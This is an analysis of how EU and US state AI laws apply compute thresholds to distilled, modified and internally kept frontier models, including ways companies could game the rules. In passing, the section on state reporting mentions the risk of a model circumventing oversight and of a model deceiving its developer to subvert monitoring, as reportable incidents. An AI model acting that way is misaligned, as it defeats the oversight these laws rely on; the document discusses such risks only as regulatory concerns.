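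None of these methods reveals how much compute went into training a closed teacher, so a law that adds the teacher's compute to the student's would be unworkable for models distilled from a competitor's service. A law based only on whether the teacher was a declared model would be much easier to apply. In California, the student's developer could check whether the teacher has a transparency report, without knowing anything about its training.

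## Modification of a model by another company

A downstream modifier takes a model that another company trained, often an open one, and trains it further. Unlike a company that distils a model through a paid service, the modifier has the original model's weights. The original developer may never see the result, and the modifier may have done only a small part of the training, so legislators have to decide when the modifier must declare the new model.

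A company that modifies a model can also use more compute than the original developer. The coding tool company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A Cursor employee quoted by Digital Applied (2026) said the base accounted for about a quarter of the final model's compute, so Cursor used roughly three times as much as Moonshot. Cursor did not mention Kimi K2.5 at launch. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the connection became public only after Moonshot employees examined the model.

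### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a University of Trento summary, describes the same rule and dates the formal adoption of the Commission's guidelines to November 2025.

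If the modifier trains all the weights on ordinary text, the fraction is the number of tokens it trains on divided by the number used to train the original model. Each company's compute is 6 · P · D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, and P cancels out because it is the same for both. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit is five trillion more, whatever the model's size. The Commission chose a relative limit because a fixed number of operations would allow much less additional training on a large model than on a small one.

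The Commission expects a modification above the one-third threshold to involve enough new data to matter for copyright, and to change the model in ways that regulators and business customers need to know about. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission also expects the modification to create risks that the original provider could not have foreseen. It cites no measurements to support the threshold.

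A relative limit allows very large modifications to the largest models. A company can add 9 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 and stay below the limit of one third. If it trained a new model with an eighth as many operations as it added, it would have to notify the Commission.

A modifier often does not know how much compute the original developer used. If it cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. A modifier rarely benefits from not knowing the figure, because a systemic-risk model has normally used more than 10^25 operations, and a third of its actual compute would be a higher threshold. The exceptions are models that the Commission has classified as posing systemic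 risk despite their low compute.

Estimates leave more room for gaming, because the Commission's 30% margin of error applies to both numbers in the fraction. A modifier that overestimated the base model's compute and underestimated its own by as much as the margin allows could report 33% when the true figure was 62%. Even with an exact figure for its own compute, which it should have, it could report 33% when the true figure was 48%.

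### Duties above and below a third

A company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model beyond the limit needs to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and public training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the limit has all the duties that apply to such models. It must notify the Commission, state the compute that triggered the notification and explain how it arrived at the figure.

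The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) reads the rule as covering companies that significantly change an older model after 2 August 2025. The original developer can keep extending such a model during the grace period, but another company apparently cannot.

When a modification uses less than a third of the original model's training compute, it is unclear who is responsible for the changes. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, infers that the original provider remains responsible unless the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. The AI Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, so Orrick advises providers to secure reports and audit rights by contract. That is difficult for a company that publishes open weights, because restrictive licence terms could disqualify its model from the Act's open-source exemptions. A fine-tuned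 model could then circulate with documents that describe only the original model.

### A small addition that crosses the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and publishes the weights. Another company trains it further with 2 × 10^24 operations and sells the result under its own name. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the EU threshold, but the addition is only 22% of the original.

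The original developer does not have to notify, because its own model stopped at 9 × 10^24 and an unrelated company's work is not part of that model's lifecycle. The modifier can argue that it does not have to notify either, because it stayed below a third and is therefore not a provider. It can cite the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which presents the fraction as the test and not just as an indication.

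The European Commission's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, would have covered this case. A company that modified a model would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the compute used for the original model and the modification together exceeded 10^25, and if the company knew or should have known the original figure. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model's systemic risks. The final guidelines omit the rule without explaining why.

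The Commission could still argue that the Act's presumption applies, because it depends on total compute, including the compute used to train the existing weights. Since the one-third criterion is only indicative, the Commission could treat crossing 10^25 FLOP as a significant change in systemic risk. A court could also hold that a company that trains a model further and sells it under its own name meets the Act's definition of a provider. But it would be hard to justify fining a company that had relied on the published criterion. Restoring the draft's rule would remove this uncertainty.

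The result is odder when a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, because it must then use the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A modification that takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP is about sixty times over that limit, so the modifier counts as a provider, while a competitor that made the same modification but knew the original figure does not.

### Two modifiers in a row

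Suppose Company A trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and notifies the Commission. Company B adds 9 × 10^24, which is 30% of A's total, and does not become a provider. Company C takes B's version and adds 1.2 × 10^25.

If "the original model" means A's model, the limit is 10^25 and C must notify. If it means the model that C received, the limit is a third of 3.9 × 10^25, or 1.3 × 10^25, and C is just below it. Nobody would then notify, although the final model has had 70% more training than the one A declared.

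The wording allows C's modification to be measured from either B's model or A's. C did modify B's model, and the Commission counts the compute behind any weights that a company builds on, which supports measuring from B's. But measuring from A's model fits the purpose of the Commission's rule better, because the rule is based on what the original provider could foresee, and only A has assessed the model's risks.

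However, it does not fully close the gap. If C had added 9 × 10^24, as B did, neither company would have exceeded the limit under either reading, although together they would have added 60%. Orrick notes that the guidelines do not even specify whether successive changes by the same modifier are counted together, and advises modifiers to keep track of them.

The April draft avoided the dispute by using a fixed limit of about 3.3 × 10^24 for systemic-risk models, which both B and C exceed. (Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) mistakenly describes the threshold as unchanged between the two texts.) The Commission could keep the fraction but count every modification since the last version for which a provider took on the duties, which would put C at 70%. B would have to give C its compute figure, and the Commission could make this a condition of B's exemption.

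### Two definitions of training compute

The one-third rule, too, counts only the compute used for parameter updates if the original is an ordinary model, and cumulative compute if it is a systemic-risk model. The European Commission does not specify which definition applies to the modification's compute, but the fraction makes sense only if both amounts are measured the same way.

The choice matters for reinforcement learning. Suppose an ordinary model took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, all in parameter updates. A modifier uses 2 × 10^24 operations to generate attempts and 1.5 × 10^24 to learn from them. Only the learning counts, so the modification comes to 25% of the original compute. If every figure were ten times larger, the original would be a systemic-risk model, so the generation would count too and the modification would come to 58%.

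The definition can also benefit the modifier. If the developer of a systemic-risk model used 6 × 10^25 operations for parameter updates and another 6 × 10^25 for synthetic data, a modifier that adds 2.5 × 10^25 in updates has used 21% of the original model's compute. If only updates counted, the figure would be 42%.

The accounting could even reverse the answer for the small addition. If 3.5 × 10^24 of the original 9 × 10^24 operations went into synthetic data, the original model's compute counts as 5.5 × 10^24 in the fraction. The addition of 2 × 10^24 is then 36%, so the modifier is a provider, and it has to notify because the cumulative total is still 1.1 × 10^25. An outsider could estimate the compute for parameter updates from the model's size and training tokens, but would rarely know how much synthetic data the developer generated.

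### Fine-tuning through the developer's interface

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the model on its own servers and keeps the new weights. The European Commission decides case by case who the modifier is, and it says control over the weights may be an important factor. The developer has that control here, so it is probably the modifier. If so, the added compute counts toward the developer's own model, and the one-third rule does not apply.

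When a customer adds 2 × 10^24 operations to the model trained with 9 × 10^24, who must notify depends on how the customer trains it. If the customer downloads the weights, perhaps nobody has to notify. If it trains the model through the original developer's interface, the developer's model passes 10^25 operations and the developer must notify. A developer just below the threshold therefore has a reason to let customers download its weights for large modifications.

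The incentive is reversed when the developer has already declared the model. A customer that wants to add 40% to the model's training compute can avoid becoming a provider by training through the developer's interface, and the developer does not have to notify the Commission again. The Commission could require whoever sells the modified model under its own name to count the compute, regardless of whose servers ran the training.

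It is harder to tell who controls a model when a third company hosts the training. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot stated that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform under a commercial partnership. Fireworks may have stored the weights, but Cursor's training produced the new model and Cursor sold it under its own name. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed for it and markets it under its own name, so Cursor fits this definition best.

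### Fixed limits in US law

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, used a fixed limit instead of a fraction. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and, as Pistillo and Villalobos note, cost more than $10 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% utilisation, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the cost condition would have mattered only if prices fell by more than three quarters.

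The limit was 30% of the compute of a base model of 10^26 operations, close to the Commission's third, and 3% for a base model of 10^27. A fixed limit therefore becomes relatively stricter as models grow. It also does not depend on which model in a chain is the original. The bill placed copies with less fine-tuning in a separate class, "covered model derivative", along with unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

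California, New York and Illinois did not set a separate threshold for companies that modify another company's model, so an unrelated company can use the same argument as a subsidiary that continues its parent's training. If it adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^25, it produces a frontier model but can deny being a frontier developer, because it did not use 10^26 operations itself. A company that adds 9 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 can make the same argument.

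Counting the original training run toward the modifier's compute, as an attorney general could argue for, would make the law too broad. Someone who spent $100 on fine-tuning an open frontier model could then have to give the state a transparency report. A court might exclude such a small change as immaterial, but the legislatures set no figure for what is material. New York's rule on groups "acting in concert" also does not cover companies that never agreed on a plan.

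The table applies each rule to the two cases, with all compute figures ten times larger for the US laws.

| Rule | Small addition that crosses the threshold | Company B, then Company C |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft, April 2025 | Modifier notifies if it knew or should have known the original compute | B and C both notify |
| EU final guidelines | Nobody, if the one-third criterion decides | B does not; C does only if A's model is the original |
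| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered, because the base is not covered | B and C both create new covered models |
| Current state laws | Frontier model, but the modifier can dispute its duties | B can dispute its duties; C used more than 10^26 operations itself and is covered |

### Comparing behaviour instead of compute

Regulators could also consider how differently the modified model behaves from the original. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes two ways to measure this.

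They prefer to compare capability profiles. An evaluator tests both models on tasks of graded difficulty, estimates each model's level in four cognitive domains and adds up the absolute differences:

d = Σ |original level − modified level|

Suppose company B modifies company A's model, raising its level by 0.5 in one domain and 0.2 in another, a distance of 0.7. Company C then raises the levels of B's model in the same domains by 0.3 and 0.4, also a distance of 0.7. Both companies changed the levels in the same direction, so the distance from A's model to C's is 1.4. With a limit of 1.0, C's model would be new compared with A's but not compared with B's, so a legislator would still have to define which model counts as the original.

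The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions, using a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement):

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the average probability that the two models choose the same option, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. If both models give the correct option an average probability of 80% on four-option questions, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.90 then gives a κ of 0.71. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and lower values mean the models differ more.

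A regulator could not simply require a κ close to 1, because an uncertain model scores below 1 even against an identical copy. For example, a model that assigned 80% probability to the correct option on every question and split the rest evenly among the other options would score 0 against its copy. The original model's score against itself would be a better baseline.

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no limit for either measure and regard the choice of limit as a matter of policy. They give no cost figure but expect that testing may be "moderately burdensome". Capability profiles would save some work because the same tests could help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Still, a modifier would need results for both the original model and the modified one.

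To reduce the burden, the researchers suggest looking for indicators that are easier to measure. An experiment would apply one method of modification at different strengths to several models, measure how much their profiles change, and check whether compute, cost or the amount of data predicts the change. The researchers outline this experiment but did not run it. Compute cannot be the only indicator, because quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, can change a model's behaviour without any training.

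Small amounts of training can also change specific abilities a great deal. Pistillo and Villalobos present three families of models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, that were fine-tuned with less than 10% of the original compute. They conclude that fine-tuning can have a significant effect on narrow tasks but usually does little for general ability. The one-third rule would not cover any of these modifications, or DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into existing open models, which used far less compute.

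The capability profile might miss some of them too. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it unsuitable for detecting a model that has improved at only a few specific tasks. CAPA can detect such changes if the evaluator picks the right questions, so a modifier that chose its own benchmarks could avoid the areas it had changed. Neither measure is designed to detect that a model has become more willing to help with dangerous requests while its abilities stayed the same. Pacchiardi's team mentions adding such tendencies to the profile in future work.

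A modifier can calculate a compute fraction before training starts, but can run a behavioural test only afterwards. The fraction is adequate for deciding who must document new training data, since it roughly tracks how much data the modifier added. It is a poor test of whether a modification has made a systemic-risk model more dangerous, so the Commission would do better to require targeted tests for that, even when the modification uses less than a third of the original model's training compute.

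*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses a similar duty for a limited group of modifiers, who would have to test for new dangerous capabilities or report risks and incidents. It also considers making the original developer responsible for reducing the risks of later modifications. The developer can screen the training data that customers send through its interface, but it has little control over weights it has published.

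## What counts as deployment, and models kept for internal use

A company can train a model well above every threshold and still not have to publish a report, because many duties begin only when it makes the model available to outsiders. In California, New York and Illinois, the transparency report depends on deployment. In the EU, most duties depend on placing the model on the market. A developer may avoid both triggers by keeping its best model for its own staff, and perhaps selling a smaller one distilled from it, even if it doesn't dispute the compute count.

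Developers also hold models back because the models are unfinished, too expensive to run for customers or too dangerous, so an unreleased model is not in itself a sign of threshold gaming. The public learns equally little about the model whether or not the developer is gaming a threshold.

### Recent evidence of unreleased models

In November 2026, OpenAI published a chart of its models' pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, points out that the chart includes an internal model. On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's equivalent chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)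 that Anthropic's chart ends with three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. Anthropic had released none of them. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on a combined measure of capability.

The August model had therefore stayed inside the company for at least three months. A loss chart does not show how many operations were used to train a model. Anthropic puts most of its 2026 releases below 10^26 operations, so the three internal models may not be frontier models under state law either.

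Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep such models permanently internal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources for the news site Axios, who said many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can...*, lists the options under debate: internal use only, narrower products with limited outside access, or an end to training more powerful models.

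According to Mills, OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back. The sources are anonymous and describe a debate rather than a decision. But if either company kept its most capable model for internal use only, that model would never trigger a transparency report.

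### From the budget to the release

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large company approves a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. The run starts on 1 April, using 100,000 chips that together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It passes 10^25 operations on 3 April and 10^26 on 29 April, and ends on 28 May. The company's researchers use the model from June, 20 partner companies get a preview in September, and the public gets access in November.

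| Event | EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the run | Notification within two weeks of the company expecting to reach 10^25 FLOP | None | None for planning alone | None for planning alone |
| Starting the run | Model's lifecycle begins, with continuous risk assessment for a systemic-risk model | Company becomes a frontier developer. Large: published risk framework | As in California. Large: also a disclosure statement on file | Company becomes a frontier developer. Large: disclosure statement on file; framework from 2028 |
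| Finishing the run | No new duty | No new duty | No new duty | No new duty |
| Using the model internally | Counts as market placement if essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU | Large: summaries of internal-use risk assessments. All: critical safety incidents | As in California | As in California |
| Giving it to selected partners | Market placement if the company supplies it commercially in the EU, even for free | Transparency report, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model | As in California | As in California, but the exception also covers researching the model |
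| Releasing it to the public | Market placement, if the release includes the EU | Transparency report, unless the preview already required one | As in California | As in California |

Under the Commission's reading, the company must notify by 15 March, 17 days before the first operation. In the US states, it publishes a transparency report in September or November, depending on the purpose of the preview.

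None of the four laws imposes a new duty when training ends, although that is when anyone can first test the whole model. A developer can keep a finished model for a year without reaching the next event in the table.

The state definitions are also slightly unclear about a model in mid-training, because they define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If the developer lost control of the model on 20 April, after 6.6 × 10^25 operations, it could argue that no frontier model existed yet and that it had no incident to report. An attorney general could reply that a company becomes a frontier developer by starting to train "a frontier model", so the legislatures must have counted the unfinished model as one.

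### Notification before release in the EU

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model fits badly with early notification. It excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model still in training is surely in development. If the exclusion covers it, it is not yet a general-purpose model, so it cannot be a systemic-risk model and the developer has nothing to notify.

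The European Commission reads the Act differently, counting development before market placement as part of a model's lifecycle. It relies on Recital 112, which explains that developers allocate compute in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will reach the threshold. A good argument for this reading is that every model is in development until its release, so the rule on advance notification would have no effect if the exception always applied. But the guidelines quote the exception without explaining how it fits with notification during training.

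A developer that wanted to avoid declaring a model could argue the opposite from the Act's own text. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on models before they reach the market. Recital 97 links providers' obligations to placing a model on the market. The Act defines a provider as someone who "develops" a general-purpose model, or has one developed, "and places it on the market".

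That definition is loosely drafted, so the Commission could argue that anyone who develops a model is a provider, and that the requirement to place the model on the market applies only to a company that has others develop its model. The Commission's own examples weaken this argument, because every provider in them also puts the model on the market or uploads it to a repository.

A court could reconcile the provisions by asking what the developer intends. A company that plans to sell its model in the EU would have to notify during training, while one that trains a model purely as an experiment would not. Both provisions would then have some effect, but a company could delay notification by putting off the decision to sell. If it trained the model in April and decided in November to sell it in the EU, it could claim that its two weeks to notify began in November. An inspector would need board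 papers, sales forecasts or draft contracts to show that the company had already decided in March.

### Internal use as market placement

The Act defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available in the Union, and "making available" as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company that runs a model only for its own staff does not obviously supply it to anyone. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a general handbook on EU product rules, making a product for one's own use does not normally count as placing it on the market.

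Even so, the European Commission's examples of market placement include some internal use. A model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or for work that affects people's rights in the Union. This is the converse of an exemption in Recital 97, which covers purely internal processes that are not essential to providing such a product or service and do not affect anyone's rights.

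The same recital also supports a broader reading, because straight after the exemption it adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. One could conclude that a model above 10^25 FLOP is never exempt, whatever the company does with it. The developer would answer that a recital cannot create a duty, and that no obligation is "relevant" to a model that has not reached the market. The Commission's example falls between these positions.

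The guidelines do not define "essential". One test would be what happens if the company switches the model off. If the model screens every message in a public chatbot for abuse, the company would probably have to suspend the service, so the model is essential. A model that helps the legal department draft contracts is not essential, because customers would not notice its absence.

A company can meet the condition about people's rights through a use unrelated to its products. If its personnel department in Dublin uses the research model to rank job applicants, that use affects the applicants' rights, and the company has arguably placed the model on the market.

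### How the US states define "deploy"

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a frontier model "available to a third party" to use, modify, copy, or combine with other software. It excludes giving a third party the model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same wording, and the Illinois General Assembly added "researching" to the exception.

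Use by a company's own employees therefore never counts as deployment, even if thousands of them use the model all day. There is no equivalent to the EU's test of whether the use is essential to a product.

The legislatures did not define "third party". They defined "affiliate", but used the term to add up a group's revenue. A company that gives its model to a subsidiary with a separate business could claim that the model has stayed within the group. The attorney general could reply that a subsidiary is a separate legal person. This matters for a conglomerate that trains a model in one company and runs its search engine, advertising and shops through others.

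It is also unclear when a model is "available" to a customer. Suppose a drug company sends the developer a list of molecules, and the developer's employees run the model on it and send back a report. The drug company paid for the model's work without ever having access to the model. In the US states, the developer can plausibly deny that it deployed the model. The Commission would treat the model as being on the market if the service is offered in the EU, because the model is essential to a service for a third party. The state legislatures could cover this case by extending "deploy" to include using a model to provide a service to others.

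### Reporting on internal use in the US states

The states regulate internal use mostly through confidential reports by large frontier developers. California also requires these developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The framework must also explain how they review their risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Developers can largely decide for themselves what "extensively" means.

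The developer must then send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. This wording does not itself require an assessment, so a company that made none would have nothing to summarise, though it might be breaching its own framework, which it must follow. The summary also does not have to list the company's unreleased models or give their compute. A company with four unreleased models could cover them all in one summary, and the office might not learn how many there are.

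A Californian developer can also replace the quarterly deadline with another "reasonable schedule" it chooses. If it sends summaries yearly, it could finish a model in February and replace it in October without sending a summary in between. New York and Illinois allow a different schedule only if their agency agrees, which is safer.

In Illinois, the duty to send summaries has no separate start date, so it appears to begin with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. The duty to have a framework starts in 2028, so during 2027 a developer must summarise any assessments it makes, but Illinois does not yet require it to plan any. California's framework requirement will fill this gap for companies that both states cover.

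Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents, even if the model involved has not been deployed. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. These reports may be the only way a state learns about a smaller company's unreleased model, and they arrive after something has gone wrong.

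New York's amended act also limits its coverage by location, applying to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, instead describes the act as covering developers that make their models available in New York. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states.

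Both summaries are adequate for released models, but the statutory text is broader and should prevail. A model that a company trains in Texas with help from ten researchers in Manhattan is "developed" partly in New York, even if no customer ever uses it. If accessibility were the only test, the New York law would not cover internal models at all, and the duty to report on internal use would be pointless.

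### A model that only automates research

Suppose the company in the example cancels the preview and the release. Its researchers use the model to write code and design experiments for a successor, and nobody outside the company ever gets access.

In the US states, the company never has to publish a transparency report on this model. It still has to send summaries of its internal-use assessments, report incidents and, in New York and Illinois, keep a disclosure statement on file. But the statement describes the company, so it doesn't have to mention the model.

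A company with revenue of $500 million or less would have to do much less. It might raise several billion dollars from investors, spend them on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and sell nothing. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so its main duty would be to report critical safety incidents. A legislature could close this gap by testing development spending as well as revenue.

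In the EU, the company would rely on the research exception. The drafters were probably thinking of a model that researchers study and improve, but the words "used for research" also fit a model that does the research. The exception covers models only "before" they are placed on the market, and it is unclear how that applies to a model that never is. Such a model could be exempt forever, or it could never qualify because no placement follows. Recital 97 is narrower than the definition. It describes models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so a company that also let its sales staff use the model would have a weaker case.

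The Commission could argue that the research model is essential to its successor, which the company will sell. Taken literally, that argument would cover any coding assistant whose absence would have delayed a product. Under the switch-off test, the research model is not essential, because today's products would keep running without it. That conclusion becomes less convincing as models do more of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish the share of AI research that AI itself performs. If a developer reported that its internal model did most of its AI research, it could hardly call the model inessential to its business.

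### A teacher that the developer never releases

An unreleased teacher is in a similar position, except that a product derived from it reaches the public. In the earlier example, the teacher was trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations and the student with 4.8 × 10^25. If only the student's own training counts, neither model needs a transparency report in the US states, because the company has not deployed the teacher and the student is below the threshold. A large developer must still cover the teacher in its framework and its confidential summaries, so the state may know about risks that the student's customers are unaware of.

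Selling text that the teacher wrote is probably not deployment either, because the buyer gets the text and not the model.

In the EU, the Commission would want a notification when the developer plans the teacher's training run, at least if the developer might sell the teacher there. If the developer always meant to keep the teacher internal, it again matters whether the teacher is essential to a product. A teacher fails the switch-off test if it finished generating training data before the student went on sale, but it comes closer to passing if it generates new data every week for updates to the student.

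The European Commission could also argue that selling the student puts the teacher on the market. It treats all of a provider's work downstream of a large pre-training run as one model because, it says, techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The argument depends on the student being downstream of the teacher's run.

This argument works for a student made by cutting down the teacher's weights. It is weak for a student that started from random weights and had its own large pre-training run. The argument would also conflict with the Commission's rule that a student's compute excludes the teacher's training, since a single model cannot have two compute totals. The Commission could settle this by stating whether a teacher counts as on the market while its provider sells a student.

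### A preview for chosen partners

Some outside access clearly falls within the US exception. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR access for ten business days to evaluate the model's ability to do AI research (METR, 2026). METR worked under an unpaid agreement.

The September preview is harder to classify. Suppose the 20 partners pay for access, use the model for their own engineering and send the developer a page of comments every month. The developer might call this a test programme. The statutes do not specify whether the developer's purpose or the partners' purpose counts, but either way the purpose must be "primary". If 95% of the partners' requests concern their own products, a court would probably find that the primary purpose is use.

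The word "researching" in Illinois's exception makes little difference here. The exception covers researching "the frontier model", so it applies to a university that studies how the model reasons but not to one that uses the model to look for new antibiotics.

If the preview is a deployment, the developer must publish its transparency report in September. It may then need no new report in November, because the model is no longer new and the developer has not substantially modified it. The September report could describe the risks of giving 20 vetted companies access, even though millions of people get the same model in November. A large developer's framework might call for another assessment then, but the statutes do not expressly require one. A legislature could require an updated report whenever a developer substantially widens access.

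The EU's rules for previews are stricter in one respect. Supplying a model to even one partner in the EU in the course of a commercial activity places it on the market, even if the partner pays nothing. For genuine testing, the developer can cite the Blue Guide, which does not treat handing over pre-production units for testing as placing them on the market. However, the Blue Guide is not binding and was written mainly with physical products in mind.

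The "limited external access" that staff at the two companies are debating would therefore usually count as deployment in the US states, because even a narrow product is available for a third party's use. But if that product runs on a smaller distilled model, customers have access only to the smaller model.

### A model withheld from the EU

A developer can also release a model everywhere except the EU. Selling the model in the United States does not make the developer a provider if it never supplies the model in the EU, and under the reading based on intention, the developer has nothing to notify.

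The model may still reach Europe inside another company's product. Suppose the developer sells a US software company access to the model, and that company builds it into an accounting program that it sells in France. The European Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market. The developer is the provider unless it has excluded "in a clear and unequivocal way" the model's distribution and use in the EU, including use inside other companies' systems. If it has, the software company becomes the provider.

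A developer might therefore use one sentence in its terms of sale to pass its duties to a customer that knows far less about the model. The customer would have to notify the Commission of a compute figure it may be unable to obtain, and assess risks without access to the weights. The rule may be designed this way to give the customer a strong reason to respect the ban. But a developer that imposed the ban on paper while helping its customers to sell in Europe would be gaming the rule. The Commission could reply that such an exclusion is not unequivocal. The guidelines do not require technical measures, such as blocking connections from the EU, and requiring them would make sham exclusions harder.

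A ban on sales does not cover the developer's own use. If the company runs the withheld model behind a service that it offers to European customers, the model is essential to that service and counts as placed on the market. The company could instead distil the withheld model into another model and sell that one in Europe, but the withheld model's status would then be uncertain.

The opposite case, a Californian company that releases a model only in Europe, is simpler. California's law does not limit "third party" to people in the state, so a release to customers in Berlin is a deployment and requires a transparency report.

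### The case against early declaration

Developers have reasonable objections to declaring unreleased models, and the most important is probably the need for secrecy. A compute figure and a date can help a rival work out how far ahead a company is. Anthropic, for example, gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers.

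This is a better argument against publication than against a confidential notice. An EU notification goes to the Commission, and the states exempt their internal-use summaries from public-records laws. New York's exemption cites the wrong section, at least in the Assembly's text of the amendment. It protects internal-use reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption despite the error, but a company with valuable secrets would prefer not to depend on that. The New York office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies, which increases the risk of leaks.

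The burden of declaring a model depends on which duties come with it. Notification takes little work, since it consists mainly of a compute figure and the method behind it. Assessing and reducing systemic risks and protecting the model against theft take much more. If full duties applied from the start of training, a company that trained ten models above 10^25 FLOP in a year and released two would have to meet them for eight models that no customer will ever use. The company could still lose control of those eight or have them stolen, so some of that work is justified, but paperwork meant for customers is not.

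Developers can also object that there is little to assess. On 15 March, the model in the example does not yet exist, and the company can offer only a budget and a forecast. The forecast improves during training. Kaplan notes that pre-training loss can predict how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he adds that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. An early assessment could therefore miss much of what makes the finished model dangerous.

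By June, this objection is much weaker, because the company has a finished model that its researchers use every day. A short confidential notice at the start of training and an assessment at the end would address the objection better than waiting for a release that may never happen.

Regulators would still have trouble checking such notices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders warning that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and calling for the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Outsiders can at least test a released model themselves and ask why it performs like its declared rivals, but to check an internal model the regulator needs access to the company's records or staff. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk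 teams. Because its purpose would be evaluation, this access should not count as deployment under the US state laws.

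## Frontier models that fall below the threshold without any gaming

A developer can count every operation, release its model to the public and still owe no transparency report because it has learned to train a strong model with less compute. Anthropic appears to have done this for much of 2026. On 4 December, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably fewer. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to stay under a legal threshold, and using less compute saves money whatever the law requires.

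### What Anthropic's figure covers

The statement covers only Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, not the company's unreleased models or other developers' models. The word "most" means that a few of the released models may be above the threshold.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. California's count also includes reinforcement learning, so the two are comparable on that point. It is less clear whether Anthropic also counted synthetic data and running teacher models, as the European Commission would.

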